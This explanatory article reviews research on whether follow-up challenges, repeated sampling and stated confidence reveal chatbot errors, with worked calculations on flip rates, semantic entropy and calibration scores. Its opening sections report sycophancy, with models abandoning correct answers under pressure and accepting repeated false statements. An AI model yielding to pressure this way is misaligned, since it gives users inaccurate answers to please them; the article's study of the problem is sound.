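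*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how often ten models abandoned right answers and, separately, how often they abandoned wrong ones. The study used seven tasks with fixed answer options and five challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to one in which the user claimed to have a doctorate. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. By contrast, education research generally finds that students who reconsider their exam answers improve their scores.

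Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so a reversal is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. The last three columns of the table give the chance that it was, calculated from this experiment's flip rates averaged over the challenges. These figures are approximate because the researchers left out some combinations of model and task.

| Model | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned | Error before the challenge | Error if the model reverses | Error if it holds firm |
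|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.3% | 10.4% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 54.9% | 29% | 37% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 69.7% | 53.4% | 25% | 30% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 12.5% | 9.7% | 21% | 25% | 20% |

When GPT-4 reversed its answer, the chance that the first answer had been wrong more than doubled, but that answer was still right about 72% of the time. A user who accepted every reversal would have had more errors than one who never asked a follow-up question. The same was true of the other three models.

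The wording of the follow-up also mattered. "Are you sure?" made the models abandon 24.8% of their right answers and 36.4% of their wrong ones. "I don't think so, are you sure?" raised these figures to 54.4% and 68.9%. The models knew just as much about the questions under the stronger wording, so the additional reversals must come from the pressure. The stronger wording also made a reversal weaker evidence that the original answer was wrong. Models were about 1.5 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one after the milder wording, but about 1.3 times as likely after the stronger one.

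Apologies are no more reliable as a sign. Cohere's Command-XL apologised in 43.0% of the conversations but changed its answer in only 14.7%, while Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% and changed its answer in 56.5%.

Naming a rival answer creates another problem, because the model can copy it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines this in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy. One of the benchmark's standard challenges says that the model is wrong without offering an alternative, while another names one from the start. The paper adds a version that does both, to allow a fair comparison of the two. Users who want to know what a model would say without a hint can likewise leave their own guess out of the question.

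Sycophancy has not gone away since 2023. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to talk models out of their answers over several turns. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o got only 27.32% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Sustained persuasion is a tougher test than a single "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but the study also found that sycophancy was increasing in newer open models. Training can help. Laban and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B on artificial conversations in which answers are challenged, which reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

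### Why a model that holds firm may be wrong

It can be reasonable to change your mind when someone disagrees, because the other person may know better. Kumaran and colleagues worked out how much disagreement should sway a model. After Gemma chose one of two latitudes, they told it that another model had chosen the other, and how often that model was right.

Suppose Gemma is 75% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that Gemma's answer is right falls to

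0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. In the version where Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched most of the time unless its confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, and its opinion was therefore worthless, Gemma needed about 77% confidence to resist. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supportive advice moved it by about the right amount.

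When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden from it and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. GPT-4o also kept its answer more often when it could see it, and it gave too much weight to opposing advice.

In an ordinary chat, the model can always see its earlier answer. Whether it holds firm therefore depends on at least three things: how confident it was, how strongly the user objects and how much its own earlier text reinforces its answer. Only the first has much to do with whether the answer is right. Gemma was more likely to stick to answers in which it had been more confident, so holding firm does provide some information. But a model that is confident in a false answer will also hold firm.

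A developer can also train a model to resist challenges in general. PaLM 2 Bison rarely changed any answer, right or wrong, and knowing that it had kept an answer lowered the chance of an error by only about one percentage point. If newer models have become harder to sway, their keeping an answer may be equally weak evidence that it is correct.

### When the conversation causes the errors

Some failures are due to how the conversation developed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received the same information bit by bit. Once they made a mistake, they did not recover.

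The models could clearly do much of the work they failed at, so a user who sees answers get worse as they add requirements can't conclude that the task is beyond the model. The drop comes at least partly from early guesses, not just from length. A model that answers before it has all the information has to guess the rest, and its later answers build on those guesses.

Fan and colleagues similarly argue that hallucinations rose in their conversations because models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that models repeated some false references from the first answer in later ones. In conversations about research papers, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 such references (about 20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

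These numbers seem too small to explain much of the rise, at least for Claude. Hallucinations may also have risen because the follow-up questions became more specific and needed rarer facts. The programming results support this, since hallucinations there became less common in later turns. The researchers attribute that drop to the questions narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function. A longer conversation doesn't necessarily produce more errors if its later questions are easier.

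Repeating a false statement can also lead a model to accept it. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona published a test of this in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to Financial Express, they presented seven models with 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but had accepted 18 by the end. In 34 of 100 sequences it went back and forth, for example rejecting a statement, accepting it and then rejecting it again.

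The other models did better. Overall, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 0.08%. The models were more likely to affirm false statements about obscure subjects, so ignorance and pressure probably work together. The experiment can't separate the effects of pressure and length, because each repetition increased both.

The researchers then showed such false affirmations to four of the models, including GPT-4o but not GPT-3.5, in a new conversation, and the models corrected all of them. If a model accepts something absurd after a long argument, that is poor evidence of what it would say if asked afresh.

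### Choosing a follow-up

The experiments by Cohen and by Laban both included GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so we can roughly compare three kinds of follow-up on one model. The table applies the hit rates and false-alarm rates to a set of answers in which 20% are wrong. The rates for cross-examination and the yes-or-no check come from TriviaQA.

| Follow-up | Warning sign | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of error with the sign | Without it |
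|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination, three times | Examiner rejects the claim | 81% | 4% | 82% | 5% |
| "Are you sure?", yes or no | Model answers "no" | 18% | 1% | 77% | 17% |
| Bare challenge | Model changes its answer | 80% | 55% | 27% | 10% |

Cross-examination and the bare challenge caught about the same share of wrong answers, but the challenge also made the model abandon more than half of its right ones. The two methods were tested on different tasks, and cross-examination used around 20 questions per claim, so the gap might be smaller for a user who asks two or three. The gap is still large enough to favour asking about the subject over asking whether the model is certain.

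The most informative follow-up is therefore a neutral, specific question whose answer the user can compare with the first one. For example, the user could ask for the birth order of all the children instead of asking "Is it really Edmund?" This works best in a new conversation, where the model can't copy its earlier answer. If the two replies conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, although the user still has to find out which. If they agree, the user can be somewhat more confident, but a model can be consistently wrong, as GPT-4 was about Hillier and Lieberman.

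## Does asking the same question again expose a guess?

A chatbot can answer the same question differently in each new conversation because it picks each token partly at random. If the model has learned a fact well, nearly all the probability goes to wordings of one answer, so the chatbot keeps giving that answer. If it hasn't, the probability is divided among many answers, and repeated attempts should disagree. This is presumably why a chatbot gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai.

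A model's sampling consistency is how much its answers agree when you ask it the same question several times. Each time has to be in a separate conversation, as with follow-up questions, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

### Turning repeated answers into a score

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced an early method of this kind in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). It checks a passage sentence by sentence:

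1. The model writes a passage, such as a short biography.
2. The software sends the same request several more times and keeps the new passages.
3. It compares each sentence of the first passage with every new passage. The less the new passages support a sentence, the more likely the sentence is to be false.

Comparing repeated answers requires no outside source. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, lists several ways to compare them, from counting shared word sequences to asking a language model to judge them. Asking a model worked best on the original test set of 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about people, but it required a lot of computation. If a sentence is only partly false, a single score for the whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong.

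Semantic entropy is a better-known measure for short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. They put the same question to the model ten times.
2. They group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, and a second language model judges whether they do.
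3. They compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher when there are more groups and the answers are spread more evenly among them.

In the simplest version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthplace ten times and answers Leeds six times, York three times and Hull once. The three groups of answers add 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten answers of "Leeds" would give 0, even if the person was born in Hull, because entropy measures only how the answers are spread.

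Grouping by meaning stops differences in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", from looking like doubt. The rule can also cause false alarms. When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

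### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping step reached 0.691, and asking the model to judge its own answer reached 0.698. The tests of hedges and references described earlier reached 0.56 and 0.67, although they used different questions and models.

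For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might discuss the person's family instead of their career. Disagreement among the new answers and the original claim predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

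The method is meant to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug might name the right protein variant in some attempts and a similar but wrong one in others. The method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this limitation matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked small and medium-sized open models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from varying errors with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the range was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance and often worse.

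Entropy can be worse than chance at separating repeated errors from right answers because repeated errors have the lowest possible entropy. Right answers can't have lower entropy, and some vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than the errors. If 80% of right answers were identical every time and 20% varied, the AUROC would be 0.40. The few measured values above 0.5 presumably arise because the sampling or grouping used to define the errors differed slightly from that used to compute the score.

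*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with four open models, three sets of questions and only three answers per question. It counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. For example, one model said three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. Disagreement between answers detected varying errors with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96, and repeated errors with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.55.

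The comparison is partly circular, as the researchers point out. They sorted the errors by how well the answers agreed and then tested whether agreement could detect them, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. They therefore kept the same two groups but instead measured how much the full responses varied in wording or in overall meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but varying errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set. In a stricter check on one model, they used separate answers to sort the errors and to measure variation. The gap remained on two question sets and nearly disappeared on the third.

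How useful repetition is for a given model therefore depends on what share of its errors repeat. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each type is. On trivia questions, 77.4% of the errors made by a model called LLaDA repeated, so its overall AUROC was

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61.

For another model, Dream, only 30.3% of the errors repeated, and the same calculation gives about 0.77. This may help explain why *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) found that existing consistency scores performed very differently across models and datasets.

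The shares are uncertain because they depend on which answers count as the same. When Darshan and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if each implied the other, LLaDA's share of repeated errors fell from 77.4% to 43.8%. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. When asked for the title of Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

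Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, so asking again may become less useful as models improve.

### When GPT-4.1 agrees with itself

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses runs of larger commercial models. In these runs, 53 people on a graduate computer science course asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question 50 times. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options. In the table, the model's answer is the most common of its 50 answers. The last column is calculated from the published averages, so it may be off by a point or two.

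| Model | Wrong overall | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% | Wrong when it was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. When its answers were highly consistent, its chance of error fell only from 52% to 48%. Ding suggests that training after pretraining may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the study did not test this explanation.

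A check with shuffled options showed that part of the model's agreement with itself came from favouring a position in the list of four options. GPQA is very hard, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for everyday questions. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the results may differ for the reasoning models that have since replaced it.

### Two scientists and one decisive fact

Questions can also be written so that a model is likely to make the same mistake every time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 2,925 such questions called Scientist QA. The researchers used Wikipedia-linked profiles to find pairs of scientists with similar careers. For each pair, they had Gemini write a description that fitted both, and then a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave a prestigious mathematics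 lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the right answer is Witten.

The researchers then tested several ways of detecting the mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Method | Information it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The model's own answers | 0.528 |
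| SelfCheckGPT | The model's own answers | 0.580 |
| MiniCheck, without contrasting the two candidates | Scientists' full profiles | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, contrasting the two candidates | Scientists' full profiles | 0.987 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance because the model often made its mistakes confidently. Hu and colleagues argue that an association learned in training, such as the one between a person and a prize, can outweigh the decisive fact in the question. The same association is present in every new conversation, so it produces the same wrong answer. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result, since semantic entropy did no better (AUROC 0.518) on the questions for which the model could give both relevant facts when asked separately. Having only two options probably reduced performance further, because three random guesses between two names all agree a quarter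 of the time.

MiniCheck, a program that checks statements against documents, did well because the profiles contained the missing information. Each profile lists a scientist's prizes, so MiniCheck could compare the two lists without using any physics. The 0.987 therefore shows how valuable a reliable source is, but it is little evidence of which method is better at detecting a model's uncertainty. The profiles also helped the models. Without them, four leading models, each tested at two settings, got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. With both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

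### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model may not share the first one's errors, so comparing their answers could expose some mistakes that repeating the question misses. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%.

Other studies seem to contradict this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one large set of results, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected if models chose wrong answers at random. On another set, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

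The two results are compatible because they measure different things. *Correlated Errors* looked only at questions that both models got wrong, but a user also benefits when the second model gets the answer right. Multiple-choice tests also offer only a few wrong answers, so two guesses are more likely to match than on open questions such as those used by Tan and colleagues.

Suppose the first model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and the second repeats two of those errors and agrees with 68 of the first model's 80 right answers. The models then agree on 70 questions, and only 3% of those answers are wrong. When they disagree, the first model is wrong 60% of the time. If the second model instead repeated ten of the 20 errors, 13% of the shared answers would be wrong, so agreement would still be evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence.

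Some mistakes are common to nearly all models. In Scientist QA, all eight model settings missed the same ten questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been almost no questions that all eight missed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large multiple-choice test that all 37 models it examined got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers on average, but its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. On one question, all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

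### Low randomness and search

Agreement between repeated answers means little if the software has removed the randomness. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice of token favours the most probable ones. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first answer's probability is 99.9%. The chance that ten answers all match rises from less than 1% to about 99%, although the model's knowledge is the same.

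Farquhar and colleagues therefore sampled their ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used 0.1 only for the answer they graded. Developers can often choose the temperature, but chat apps usually don't show it, so users can't tell how much of the agreement is due to the setting.

Search can also make answers agree. If the system finds the same web page in every new conversation, it may repeat that page's claim, whether or not the claim is true. The experiments described here tested models without search, so they don't show how often this happens. When several search-backed answers agree, users can check whether the answers link to independent sources or to the same page.

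### Asking again by hand

Users can run a simple version of this test by asking the same question, in the same words, in three to five new chats. They should leave out their own guess and the earlier answers, and turn off any feature that carries information over from past chats. They can then compare the facts in the answers, ignoring differences in wording. The answers may agree on one detail and differ on another, such as giving the same year but different days.

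You can easily miss a guess if you ask the question in only three chats. A model that gives its three candidate answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three chats about 24% of the time, and in all of five chats about 8% of the time. Darshan and colleagues labelled errors as repeated or varying, and found that labels based on three answers matched those based on 18 only about 79% of the time.

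Comparing even two answers can help expose a guess. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a conflict between two attempts flagged about two-thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones. About four in five of the flagged answers were wrong, but so were a quarter of the unflagged ones. The questions were hard, so both error rates would be lower for easier ones.

Disagreement between the answers is therefore a stronger reason to look the answer up than agreement is to accept it. For a long answer, asking separately about each important claim, as the researchers did with the biographies, is better than regenerating the whole text.

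If the answers agree but the question matters, asking a model from another developer will probably tell the user more than asking the same model in a sixth chat. When a question combines several conditions, the user can also ask about each one in a new chat. In Scientist QA, GPT-5.2 at its lower reasoning setting chose the wrong scientist in 11.8% of cases. In more than half of those cases, it answered both underlying questions correctly when the researchers asked them separately. A user who asked separately whether Einstein and Witten had won the Nobel Prize in Physics could have noticed the contradiction.

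## When a model states how sure it is, how often is it right?

Users can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right, for example by adding "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" The percentage it gives is the model's stated confidence. Researchers can test these percentages more exactly than an unprompted "probably", because they can collect every answer a model gave at 80% and count how many were right. But a model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

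### Scoring a set of percentages

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of 90%, 60% or 20% for each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the *n* answers into bins by stated confidence. If bin *b* contains *n*ᵦ answers, then

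ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

For the ten answers, this is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.31. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The Brier score needs no bins. If *q*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower score is again better. Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.81. The sum for the ten answers is 2.21, and dividing it by ten gives a Brier score of 0.221. The two wrong answers at 90% account for almost three quarters of the sum.

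The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the usual choice, each of the three confidence levels has its own bin. With only two bins, divided at 50%, the answers at 90% and 60% share a bin. Their average confidence is 79%, and 75% of them are right, so the overconfidence at 90% and the underconfidence at 60% nearly cancel, and the ECE drops from 0.31 to 0.07. Very narrow bins can instead produce a gap by chance alone, because each holds few answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

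The ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 60% confidence for all ten answers, six of which were right, its ECE would have been 0, but its Brier score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than before.

The Brier score rewards honesty in the following sense. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is

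*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.33 when it states 90%.

The second term remains even when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, and the size of the term depends on the question. A model that guesses among four equally likely options and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that states 90% confidence and has a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Brier scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, and on the same test a more accurate model usually has an advantage.

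### Fifteen models and one human

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 commercial models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they could not enter the training data. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were long calculations. The remaining half was mostly outside what a model could be expected to know: one quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the other asked for facts such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

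The researchers asked each model every question three times. An outside volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the Brier score that each would have got by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

| | Right | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
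| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores. Gemini got more questions right, but Claude's percentages better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, since they raised its score more than Gemini's did, compared with giving the same confidence every time. The one human volunteer did best by that standard, but cannot represent people in general. The differences between the top three scores are also smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

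Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its confidence was still somewhat informative, because it scored better than it would have by stating the same confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its ECE was 0.344. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

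Stating confidence accurately is easier on multiple-choice questions than in ordinary conversation. A model that has no information about the kiosk can work out that its chance of being right is about 25%, and the prompt defined 25 as guessing at random. If a user asks an open question about someone's birthday, a guess has almost no chance of being right, and nothing in the question suggests what confidence to state. On the unknowable questions, the better models gave a confidence of about 25% but were right considerably more often, possibly because the wrong options were less plausible than the researchers intended.

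The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini 3.1 models. The test did not include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.

### Confidence falls too slowly as questions get harder

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 older models, including Claude Haiku 3, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Pooling its published results for the individual question sets gives about 81% and 72% instead, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the gap is nine percentage points either way.

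That average hides large differences between question sets. The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from the published results.

| Question set | Average confidence | Right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
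| LifeEval (age at death) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 79% on the reading questions and got 93% of them right. On the logic puzzles, it stated a higher average confidence, 86%, but got only 36% right.

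These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the task harder.

LifeEval needs no list of real people because US life tables give the chance *q*ᵢ that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For someone who has reached age *a*, the true chance that a guess *k* falls within *r* years is

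Σ *q*ᵢ × (1 − *q*ₐ)(1 − *q*ₐ₊₁)…(1 − *q*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*.

The product is the chance of surviving every year before *i*. Suppose, for simplicity, that anyone who reaches a given age from 80 on has a 10% chance of dying at that age. An 80-year-old then has a 10% chance of dying at 80, a 9% chance at 81 and an 8.1% chance at 82, so a guess of 81 has a 27.1% chance of being within one year of the actual age at death. The researchers could compare each stated percentage with a known probability instead of waiting to see whether the guess was right.

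When the margin was one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of falling within that margin. When it was 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82. On a straight line through these two results, confidence would match accuracy at about 66%, and the models would be overconfident below that point.

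Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty much better than other models did. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memorising the life tables. An AI judge found strong evidence of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only responses without such evidence, although this left fewer than 50 responses for each of the three models most affected.

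### Why the hard-easy effect arises

A model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without any general tendency to exaggerate. Suppose a test contains 100 easy questions, of which a model gets 95% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 35% right. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, the best confidence it can state for every question is 65%, its average accuracy. It is then perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but overconfident by 30 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 30 points on the easy ones.

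A model that can partly tell hard questions from easy ones will show a smaller version of the same pattern. Michael and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. It probably doesn't fully explain the LifeEval results, because the question states the margin. One year is clearly much narrower than 20, yet most of the models still did not lower their confidence enough.

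If noise causes much of the effect, no single figure can describe how overconfident a model is. A test with more hard questions will show more overconfidence from the same model, so the nine-point average would have been different with another mix of questions.

A model's stated confidence tends to be most inflated outside its competence, because its accuracy is low there. This is also where users most need a warning. Answers given with 80% confidence can be nearly always right in one subject and mostly wrong in another, so comparing percentages within one subject is safer than comparing them across subjects.

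### Very hard questions and simple facts

Some of the most recent calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Its creators selected questions that leading models of the time had failed. Scale AI, which runs the test's leaderboard, asks each model for its confidence and calculates a root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. For the ten answers above, it would be 0.32, compared with an ECE of 0.31.

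The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. The table's last column shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Right | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
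| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's percentages were almost as badly calibrated as if it had claimed certainty every time. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench, with ECEs of only 0.09 and 0.07. One would expect this contrast from the hard-easy effect, but the measures, prompts and question formats also differed.

Some of the reference answers may be wrong too. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If a model confidently gives a correct answer that is marked wrong, its calibration looks worse than it is.

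These figures predate Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which get 55.5% and 54.9% of the questions right at their strongest settings, according to Artificial Analysis. Higher accuracy would reduce the calibration error if the models' confidence stayed the same, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they are better at recognising their mistakes.

BoolQ's simpler questions are closer to what most people ask chatbots, although they are all true-or-false and the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, before GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99%, and it got 85% of the 2,503 questions right. OpenAI's o3 got 86% right, but its confidence averaged only 83%. A user comparing their confidence would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was more likely to be right. On SciQ, all 11 models got more than 90% right, and 10 of them were underconfident on average.

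There is little equivalent evidence for newer commercial models, partly because developers don't publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other model families. They found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed that the model was less well calibrated after learning from human feedback.

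### The request shapes the number

A model might give different percentages depending on how it is asked, so part of any measured miscalibration may come from the prompt's wording. ConfidenceBench told models what 100, 50 and 25 meant on its scale, while Michael and colleagues asked for an honest estimate and, in multiple-choice tests, a separate probability for every option. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have influenced their results, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call for standard prompts.

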